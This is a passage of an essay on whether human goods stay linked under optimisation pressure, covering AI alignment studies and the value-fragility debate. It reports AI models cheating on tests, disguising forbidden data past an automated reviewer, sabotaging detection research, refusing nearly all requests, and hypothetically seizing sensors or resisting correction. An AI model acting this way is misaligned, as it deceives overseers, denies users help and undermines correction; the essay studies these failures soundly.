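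Social media companies have optimised for a similar measure for much longer. Their ranking programs predict which posts a person will click on, like or reply to. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's ranking chose for users with the most recent posts from the accounts they followed. The ranking showed them more angry political posts and more hostility towards the other side. Users slightly preferred the ranking's choices overall, but not its choice of political posts.

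Engagement still tracked what people wanted in most areas, but not in one where anger attracts replies. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility but had a drawback, since it also tended to show people fewer posts from the other political side. The study measured reactions to individual posts, so it does not show how either ranking affects people's lives over months or years.

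### Whether values separate inside a model

An AI system might also link different values internally, so that training on one changes the others. The strongest evidence for this comes from training that makes models behave worse. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user about them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

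The effect depended on what the examples implied about the assistant. Training on the same insecure code did not produce the effect when the user in the examples had asked for the code for a security class. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced a similar effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about sport.

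Another experiment more closely resembles pressure on a target. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks where it could pass the tests by cheating. After learning to cheat, the model also became more deceptive and sometimes sabotaged research meant to detect such behaviour. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented much of this other misconduct, though it still cheated. Wang and colleagues also treat small shortcuts as a possible route to deception and other serious misconduct in their survey.

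In these experiments, traits that people regard as good or bad stayed linked, so the model got worse on many of them at once. This is probably because the traits occur together in the text the model learned from, where people who secretly plant flaws in code tend to have other bad intentions. The result suggests that an AI system's values are not always easy to separate. However, the link was loose, since about four in five of the GPT-4o model's answers to the selected questions were not harmful. It was also a link between a model's behaviours, which is different from a link between health, meaning and friendship in a person's life.

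*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead tested which of two linked features a model follows once they are no longer paired. Each prompt described a user's choices between AI assistants. One user might always choose an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. These choices don't show whether the user cares about avoiding harm or about formal writing. The model then had to predict the user's choice with the styles swapped, between an assistant that avoids harm but writes informally and one that is fair but writes formally.

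Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta followed the deeper value in only 30 per cent of about 105,000 trials, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Giving the models 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse. Explicitly telling the models to follow the value raised the rate to 33 per cent, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent. The rate varied by value, from below average for keeping promises to 51 per cent for tradition.

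A system that had learned somebody's preferences this way might follow the style instead of the value as soon as circumstances changed. But the test is deliberately extreme, because the value and the style predict the user's choices equally well, so neither prediction is strictly wrong. In the human checks, people could match assistants to values with 91 per cent accuracy, but the researchers had told them which value the user held, so the checks do not show that people would beat the models at the same task. The models also learned only from examples in a prompt, with no change to their parameters, and all nine are now well behind the leading systems.

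### Measuring several goods at once

If one measure is too narrow, developers can score a model on many. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which does this with 1,229 questions in seven areas (the six domains of the Global Flourishing Study, plus faith). Other AI models grade many of the answers, and the benchmark combines the seven results with a geometric mean, as the Human Development Index does with its own components.

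The best of 28 models scored 72 out of 100. Models tended to do worst on faith, character and meaning. Some of these low scores may reflect disagreement about what a good answer is, particularly on faith, where many people would not want a chatbot to offer guidance unless asked. The benchmark grades only what a model says about living well. Finding out whether its users live better would take a trial that follows people over time, as the cash programmes did.

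*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between pushing on one measure and pushing on several. Teams of AI agents developed and tested ways to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and making up facts. Each team worked on one fault and tried to improve results on three to five tests of it together. The score was again a geometric mean, here of the share of the possible improvement achieved on each test, so the whole score was zero if any result did not improve.

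The best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, for all ten faults. But when the researchers gave a team only one test for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in a document it is reading, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. The team's method achieved 70.9 per cent of the possible improvement on its own test, but 2.0 per cent on a second test of the same fault and −11.9 per cent on a third. Teachers who drill old exam papers produce the same pattern. Having only one test clearly caused the failure here, because the teams with several tests used the same kind of agent and the same training budget.

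Single tests also rewarded a crude solution in another experiment, where agents tried to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. On two of the three tests, the methods that scored best taught the model to refuse nearly everything. Some left it answering only 6 per cent of harmless requests. The researchers rejected these methods only because they had also measured helpfulness, requiring the model to answer at least 58 per cent of harmless requests.

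The study tested for only some losses outside its targets. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but they acknowledge that their methods may have harmed other abilities. They also did not check whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks. In a separate experiment, an AI agent tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, on all ten faults together. Because fixing one fault can worsen another, the researchers rejected any method that made one of the ten significantly worse, or that made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests or to notice that it was being tested. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on those faults, close to the finished model's 72 per cent, but Chen and colleagues caution that this does not establish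 how well behaved the model is overall.

The agents themselves were under pressure to score well, and 39 of their 1,601 attempts involved cheating. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In a few, it disguised forbidden training data to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the cheating produced a method that the researchers reported as a success, but Gao and colleagues had left this kind of behaviour out of their curves in 2022 because the models of the time were too weak for it.

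## What the policy cases can show about the fragility of human values

Researchers were debating whether human goods stay correlated under pressure well before anyone measured over-optimisation in a chatbot. They ask what would happen if a machine much more capable than people reshaped the future according to goals that were almost, but not exactly, human. This is a far more extreme case than any government campaign.

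### One missing component

Much of the debate goes back to *Value is Fragile* (2009), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shape it. He fears a dull and pointless future, not an unfamiliar one, and would welcome strange beings with pleasures nobody today could understand.

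Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes one component of human values and keeps the rest. A mind that lacked only the dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued the feelings of friendship and discovery, but not real friends and discoveries, would produce only the feelings. A mind that did not value conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is unsure whether this is possible. He concludes, "A single blow and all value shatters", but adds that only some blows would do this.

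Yudkowsky argues that the human dislike of repetition is a product of our evolution, so even a very intelligent machine would not necessarily find endless repetition pointless. A machine with other goals would explore only until further exploration stopped helping it achieve them, then repeat the best option it had found.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) objects that these examples show only what happens when a component is missing altogether. An AI that learns values from many examples is more likely to get all of them slightly wrong, which might do little harm.

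To see how different these errors are, suppose there are 100 units of resources to divide among five goods. If a future is worthless without all five, one could measure its worth with a geometric mean, the kind of average used in the Human Development Index.

The best division gives each good 20 units. The table compares it with the divisions that three mistaken systems would produce. The last column scores the same divisions by a milder rule, the sum of the square roots of the five amounts, which lets plenty of one good partly make up for the lack of another.

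| Mistake in the system's goal | Division of resources | Worth if all five goods are needed | Worth on the milder view |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 22.4 |
| Every good weighted slightly wrongly | 25, 22, 20, 18, 15 | 19.7 | 22.3 |
| One good left out | 25, 25, 25, 25, 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Goods treated as interchangeable | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 10 |

Slightly wrong weights reduce the total value by less than 2 per cent on either view. Leaving out a good removes all of the value if all five are needed, but only about a tenth on the milder view. The system in the last row includes all five goods and may weight them almost perfectly, but it treats a unit of one as always able to replace a unit of another. It therefore puts everything into the good with the highest weight, even if that weight is only slightly higher than the others. So a small error in how the goods combine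 can have very different results from a small error in the weights.

Real human goods seem to combine in both ways. A child who dies cannot go to school or make friends, so every other good depends on survival. But people in rich countries who report less meaning still seem to benefit a lot from their health and safety.

### Typical faces and the most face-like image

Grace compares learning values to learning faces. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet programs that generate faces almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might leave it out, and Grace thinks a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom in the same way.

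Jenner and Treutlein reply in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022) that these programs succeed by producing images similar to the ones they learned from. An AI that has to do better than any human example cannot rely on similarity. The obvious alternative is to search for whatever a trained model scores highest, but the image that a face-recognition program scores highest doesn't look like a face. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised the same objection.

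This is a good objection to maximising a learned score, but developers can instead combine the score with a model of what is typical, as they do when they penalise a chatbot for moving far from its starting point. This works well for faces, because a good face is fairly typical. It may work less well for a plan to cure a disease nobody has cured, since a successful plan might have to be unlike anything people have tried.

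Jenner and Treutlein agree with Grace that some small errors are harmless. Suppose the system's score for every possible outcome is within ε of its true worth. The system picks the outcome with the highest score, so:

true worth of its choice ≥ its score − ε ≥ score of the best outcome − ε ≥ true worth of the best outcome − 2ε

The loss is at most 2ε however hard the system searches, but this guarantee requires the score to be nearly right everywhere. Jenner and Treutlein worry about a score that is nearly right in ordinary situations and badly wrong in a few. In their example, an AI takes control of the sensors people use to watch it and makes everything look fine. If the AI learned its score from people's reactions to what they saw, that outcome would score very well. Testing the system on ordinary cases, as one would test a face generator, might never reveal the problem.

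### How hard a system has to optimise

In ordinary life, people with similar goals usually take the same actions. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. If they had much more power, the utilitarian might replace people with machines that produce pleasure efficiently, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might consider the other's future a terrible loss.

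The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the general argument in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Two goals may be correlated among the options people normally consider, but extreme optimisation searches a much larger space, where the correlation may disappear. If it does, we can't infer from the highest score on the wrong goal how well the outcome does on the right one. The best guess is then that the outcome is worth as much as a random arrangement of matter, which is worth nothing. On this account, similar values diverge only when optimisation is somewhat extreme. Two slightly different ideas of honesty would lead to the same behaviour most of the time, whereas paperclips and human happiness are so different that even mild pursuit of one does little for the other.

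Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, because its supporters haven't yet explained when and why the correlation disappears. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, a reference article on the same problem, also says that nobody has stated the exact conditions convincingly, and that picking the highest score works well when both quantities follow a bell curve. The proofs about heavy-tailed errors provide some of the missing conditions, but only for simple selection.

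Arbital notes that a system that made people truly happy would also produce more smiles than usual, but one that maximised the number of smiles might cover the world with microscopic smiling faces without making anyone happier. The same asymmetry can hold for policy indicators that are effects of a good life and not causes of it.

The argument also seems to apply between people. Carlsmith points out that some humans sincerely think repeating a perfect experience forever would be fine. If small differences in values are enough to ruin a future, most people's ideal futures may be nearly worthless to other people. People might come to agree if they reflected for long enough, but nobody has shown that they would. Grace concludes, more hopefully, that human values span a range, and that a future run by an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse than one run by some other person.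 This is only mildly reassuring, because the leaders who ordered the Great Leap Forward also had human values.

People also disagree about whether anyone will build systems that optimise this hard. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways, and expects customers to want the same from AI. Jenner and Treutlein answer that competition makes goals harder to reach. An AI that places advertisements well might win an election for one party, but once the other party has one too, winning requires a stronger AI.

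In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) criticises how Yudkowsky and Soares use this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith agrees that even minor flaws could matter in a system that pursues long-term results and optimises extremely hard. But Carlsmith argues that people don't need to build such systems, and that an AI with strange motives could still follow instructions safely where it matters.

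### Separable goods and one-sided goals

Arguments about value fragility often conflate two questions. The first is whether human goods stay correlated when somebody pursues only one of them, and the second is whether an AI would have goals that one-sided.

The policy cases are direct evidence on whether human goods stay correlated under pressure, because they show how real people's health, schooling or freedom changed while a government pushed on something else. In Romania more births came with more deaths among mothers, while in Andhra Pradesh bonuses for maths and language came with better results in science. Whether goods separate depends on the goods and the method, so the cases count against the view that they always separate under pressure and the view that they never do.

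The policy cases show very little about what goals an AI would have. A ministry's target is narrow because a contract or law has to name something officials can count. A language model learns from an enormous amount of writing about everything people care about, and then from judgements of whole answers. How clinics responded to vaccination payments doesn't help predict what goals that training produces. At most, the policy cases show that organisations are tempted to reward whatever is easy to count. AI companies face the same temptation, as OpenAI did with users' thumbs-up ratings.

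Learning about values is also different from having them. A contributor to the online discussion *Fragility of value vs LLMs* points out that a superintelligent machine built to make paperclips could know exactly what people value and still make paperclips. A chatbot's good understanding of ethics is therefore weaker evidence about its goals than it seems. It is still some evidence, because training can only reward a system for acting on an idea it has learned.

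Even on the question about people, the policy evidence covers only some of the losses Yudkowsky describes. His examples remove boredom, contact with reality and consciousness, which no government has been able to remove. A government that ignores people's need for variety still governs people who get bored and do something about it. The losses in the policy cases were also much smaller than the ones in his essay, so they can't show whether a future could lose almost all its worth. The Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions, but most of China's people survived it, and so did nearly everything they cared about.

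### Protections that an AI might not face

A government may try a few schemes over several years, while a capable AI could compare millions of plans. An example in Arbital helps explain why this matters. Suppose five options are each worth $10, and estimates of their value are typically off by about $2. A sixth option would lose $20, but estimates of its value are typically off by about $100. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will choose the bad one about 37 per cent of the time. With five such bad options, the figure rises to about 90 per cent. Picking the highest estimate tends to select the options people understand least, whether they are good or bad, and a wider search finds more of them.

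Governments also rely on staff who care about things the target leaves out. Teachers kept some time for untested work, and provincial officials in China gave grain back to starving villages before the central government changed course. An AI that did the work itself would have no such staff. Its training would determine whether it cared about the things left out, whereas the people a government hires already care about some of them.

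Law and habit also set lower bounds. A school under pressure cannot legally stop feeding its pupils, and most head teachers would never consider it. Grace points out that society keeps even ill-meaning people from doing much harm by making harm against their interests, and suspects that this works for a smaller range of values as the agent being restrained becomes more capable. A fine, for example, deters only people who expect to be caught and made to pay.

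Finally, people could reverse bad policies. Indian voters ended the sterilisation drive after 21 months. Reversal gives less protection when harm grows faster. If people take two years to notice and stop a harmful programme, it will have grown fourfold if it doubles every year, but about 4,000-fold if it doubles every two months. People can also reverse a decision only while they hold power over whoever made it. Competition among several AI systems would not restore that power by itself, because a balance between systems that place no value on human health would not protect anyone's health.

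### Ways the policy cases exaggerate the danger

Most of the targets were crude. A payment per vaccinated child or a quota of sterilisations leaves out nearly everything a health service is for. AI developers can score a system on many measures at once, and when Chen and colleagues did this, the improvements carried over to tests the agents had not encountered.

Some of the best-documented failures are also not evidence about whether human goods stay correlated under pressure, because the reported gain was false, as with the retyped ambulance times. Cases involving coercion are hard to interpret for a different reason, since force does harm even when the goods themselves don't conflict. An AI could also use force, but the danger would then come from its power over people rather than from a weak correlation between the things they value.

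People mostly remember the campaigns that went badly, and the thought experiments are skewed in the same way, since Yudkowsky chose components whose loss would be disastrous. Grace reports being unable to describe a catastrophic difference in goals that is as slight as the ones training might plausibly leave behind. This is weak evidence, since people also failed to foresee what killing sparrows would do, but anyone who claims that small errors are usually fatal should give some examples.

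AI systems can also represent much more of the goal than a contract can. The minister who paid for clinic births wanted healthy babies, but a clinic could meet the terms of the payment whether or not the babies were healthy. A language model given the same instruction could infer what the minister wanted and warn that the clinics had too few nurses. However, AI systems don't always use this information. In the *Deep Value Benchmark*, nine models predicted people's choices from an assistant's style more often than from its underlying value.

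These considerations affect different estimates, so they don't simply cancel out. Crude targets and badly chosen samples mostly lead people to overestimate how often a strong push goes wrong, while the missing protections mostly lead them to underestimate how bad it would be if an AI's push went wrong. A reader could reasonably conclude that failures with AI would be rarer but much worse than the history of forceful campaigns implies.

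### What greater capability would do to each mechanism

False figures should become a bigger problem wherever the same system does the work and reports how well it went. A more capable system could alter more records, or persuade the people who check them. Better technology also helps the people checking, as automatic monitors did with China's air pollution, but only if the system being checked doesn't control the monitors. A system that can easily fake its score has no need to take resources from anything else, but it would have a reason to stop people from correcting the score, and that could conflict with many other things people value.

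When effort moves towards the target and away from other goods, greater capability eases the conflict only if there is a level of the target that counts as enough. In Neth's example of two goods, maximising x drove y to zero when resources limited 2^x + 2^y to 20. If better technology raises resources to 200, x climbs from about 4.2 to 7.6, but y is still zero. If the system instead stops once x reaches 4, there is room for a y of 2 with the old resources and about 7.5 with the new ones. People might not use that room, but they would have the chance to. Carlsmith similarly asks whether developers could make an AI's values level off in this way.

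More capable AI systems should make fewer mistakes about causes, provided their goal is the outcome itself. An AI whose goal was to keep patients alive would have good reason to find out whether suppressing extra heartbeats saves them. If its goal were to suppress extra heartbeats, understanding the heart better would only help it suppress them more thoroughly.

Developers might try to avoid this by having the AI treat its current goal as an uncertain estimate of what people value. Arbital describes how that could fail. Suppose the developers define human values as whatever human brains want most. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats people's objections as evidence and acts cautiously. Later it learns everything about brains and concludes that, by this definition, it should give everybody heroin. People shout at it to stop, but it already knows what their brains want most, so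 it learns nothing from their objections. Its uncertainty had kept it cautious, and learning more removed that uncertainty without correcting the definition.

Extreme campaigns combined force with ignorance, and a capable AI could have reduced the ignorance while making the force more effective. Any competent AI would have flagged as false the claim that a hectare could yield 450 tonnes of rice, so a government that used one and wanted to prevent a famine would have had much better warning. But the same government could also have found hidden grain more easily and relied less on officials who might give it back. The effect depends on whether those in charge care about what they are neglecting. The danger exists even if the AI has no bad goals of its own. AI Impacts considers the case in which AI serves its owners faithfully and gives a few people the power to bring about futures that most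 others would hate.

Shared gains are the hardest to predict, because goods support one another for different reasons. Some links are part of being human. A person has to be alive to be happy, so a system that sought lasting happiness for living people would have to protect their survival. Other links exist because people's work is useful. A government that wants economic growth has reason to keep its workers healthy and teach them to read, but that reason weakens if machines can do the work. An AI that pursued growth might then have less reason to look after people than a selfish government has today. Greater capability could strengthen the first kind of link, by finding better ways to keep people well, while removing links that depend on human labour.

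### The case for more worry

One could object that the policy record is too reassuring because people's resistance limited the damage. Whistle-blowers exposed the ambulance services' false response times, Romanian women found ways around the abortion ban at great risk, and Indian voters removed a government. In each case, the protection came from people whom the state needed or could not fully control. If that is why so many other goods survived, the record is much stronger evidence of people's power to resist than of how tightly human goods are tied together. A sufficiently capable AI could get its results without anyone's cooperation, so those goods would survive only if it valued them or could not reach its target without them.

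The argument from value fragility is powerful, but it mainly concerns what an AI would do with the world after taking control. It does not show that an AI would get control. Value fragility might also give an AI a motive to try, since a future run by humans could be as worthless by the AI's values as a world of paperclips is by ours. But the AI would still need an opportunity, and a future run by humans might satisfy an AI with several modest goals.

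### The case for less worry

Optimists can argue that disaster on the scale Yudkowsky describes requires a system to have a serious error in its goals, pursue them without any natural stopping point, and gain so much power that nobody can correct it. The worst government campaigns had narrow targets and leaders who silenced or ignored bad news. When leaders could see what was happening and change their methods, as in the last years of smallpox eradication, a very hard push left most other things people value intact. AI systems already learn from a much broader picture of human life than any policy target contains. If they spread gradually, people will have many chances to correct them before any one system has as much influence as a government.

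That case is convincing as long as people can tell when something has gone wrong, and it gets weaker as the world changes. Carlsmith notes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that AI will probably make the world very different, and that AI systems guided by ideas such as harmlessness and honesty will have to apply them to decisions unlike today's. Smallpox workers knew what a healthy village looked like, but people may not have so clear a picture of a good outcome when an AI system proposes something nobody has seen before.
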